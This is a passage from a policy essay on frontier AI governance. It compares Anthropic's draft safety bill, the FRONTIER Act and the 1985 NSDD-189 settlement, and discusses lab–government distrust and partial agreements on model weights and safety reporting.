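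We also can't tell from the lag how rivals catch up. Better security could lengthen the lag if they mainly steal or distill American models, but it will do little if they make the same discoveries themselves. The lag could also grow for political reasons, since the Chinese government may stop its companies from releasing their best weights.

Together these measurements suggest that closed models lead open ones by several months, and by somewhat longer in hacking. That is too short for the kind of secrets the Atomic Energy Act protects, but AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A settlement could use the lead in the same way, by placing controls on a closed model that end once an open model matches it. The withdrawn 2025 export rule had a similar exemption.

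The complaint about unequal duties is harder to answer. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar model after minimal testing. An American law can't make Moonshot test its models, but it can impose duties on American labs that reduce their lead only a little, such as reporting serious accidents. Requiring them to delay every release by six months would use up most or all of that lead.

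### Reversals and trust

RUSI's analysts infer from the events of June that the government can compel labs to provide whatever it asks them to provide voluntarily. Each lab negotiates alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just called a supply chain risk is in a weak position to refuse another request. The government also withdrew the 2025 rule on closed weights, so a lab that accepts terms today has little assurance that they will apply next year.

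Foreign customers have the same problem. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

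Officials also have reasons to distrust the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for independent evaluators while privately seeking control over what those evaluators could publish. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points to another inconsistency. In June Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", but its draft bill would override some state laws. These positions conflict only if the draft is weak, and critics disagree about whether it is.

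Parties that distrust each other can still reach a settlement, since they would hardly need binding terms if they trusted each other completely. But distrust makes pledges and private letters poor ways to set those terms. Anthropic responded to the June order by asking for a statutory process, and by October it had circulated a bill to create one among members of Congress.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's terms. The largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. In return, only Commerce could stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show that a biological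 weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Under this bill, Commerce would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak threatened damage on that scale, instead of shutting down Fable with a letter. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed showed only minor flaws. The company has an obvious interest in such a high standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

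| Test | NSDD-189 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public default | Funded research stays unrestricted | Labs may develop models if they publish plans and accept outside review | Labs may release models if they test them and accept outside review |
| Instrument of control | Classification | Suspension or restriction by the commerce secretary | Court order sought by the Commerce Department |
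| Main duty on the government | Decide on secrecy before the award | Show an imminent catastrophic risk | Prove its case to a judge |
| Durability | Presidential directive, kept since 1985 | Statute, if Congress passes it | Statute, if Congress passes it |

Both bills would come much closer to a comparable settlement than the voluntary arrangement of 2026, but neither is close to becoming law. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

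A statute would not remove distrust completely. RUSI points out that the European Union's AI Office can demand access to models under published law, yet labs are reluctant to grant that access because the office is a regulator. Still, a lab can contest a legal demand under rules it knows, which it can't do with an unpublished framework.

### A contested policy as the standard

The earlier bargain was never quite as tidy as sceptics assume when they contrast it with today's disorder. Security officials and scientists kept disputing the boundary after 1985. In March 2002 the Defense Department issued a draft regulation that would have extended information controls to basic and applied research, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). That October a House committee held a hearing on balancing openness and security.

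The restrictions have continued to grow. The AAU notes that the defense act for 2026 extended limits on funding for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions. In January 2026 the Department of War barred fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies operating in the United States and ordered further annual spot checks of awards.

So a settlement can survive exceptions, evasions and repeated attempts to narrow it, and incomplete agreement between labs and officials doesn't prove that they can't reach one. But universities defended NSDD-189 whenever an agency went too far, as they did over the SAFE Research Act. Evaluators, customers and state officials might defend a statute on safety reporting in a similar way. A promise to leave training methods unrestricted would have fewer defenders, because the leading labs don't publish most of their methods.

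### Agreement on weights or safety findings

The parties could also settle part of the question. Weights are the easiest part because they are specific files, and several of the rival proposals already include stronger protection for them. An agreed security standard would need regular updates as models and attackers improved, but the duty to protect the files could stay the same.

Deliberate release of weights is more contentious. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system that gives a developer more freedom to release a model if it demonstrates that the model is safe. This is a compromise between banning open weights and allowing unrestricted publication, and it recognizes that nobody can recall a downloaded model. But there is no agreed standard for how safe is safe enough. Without one, developers couldn't tell in advance which tier applied, and officials would have to decide case by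 case.

Disclosing safety findings has the broadest support. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require incident reports and outside review. The two sides would still argue over redactions when a finding revealed something about a training method, but a statute could specify who decides. A reporting requirement would also hold up better than a list of dangerous models as the technology changes rapidly, since a lab can report an accident whatever technology caused it.

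An agreement limited to weights and safety findings would not cover training methods. Most of the sceptical arguments apply fully to these methods, because the labs have little wish to publish them and officials can't reliably contain them. Each lab would still decide whether to share its methods, and the Commerce Department could still restrict unpublished ones by letter.
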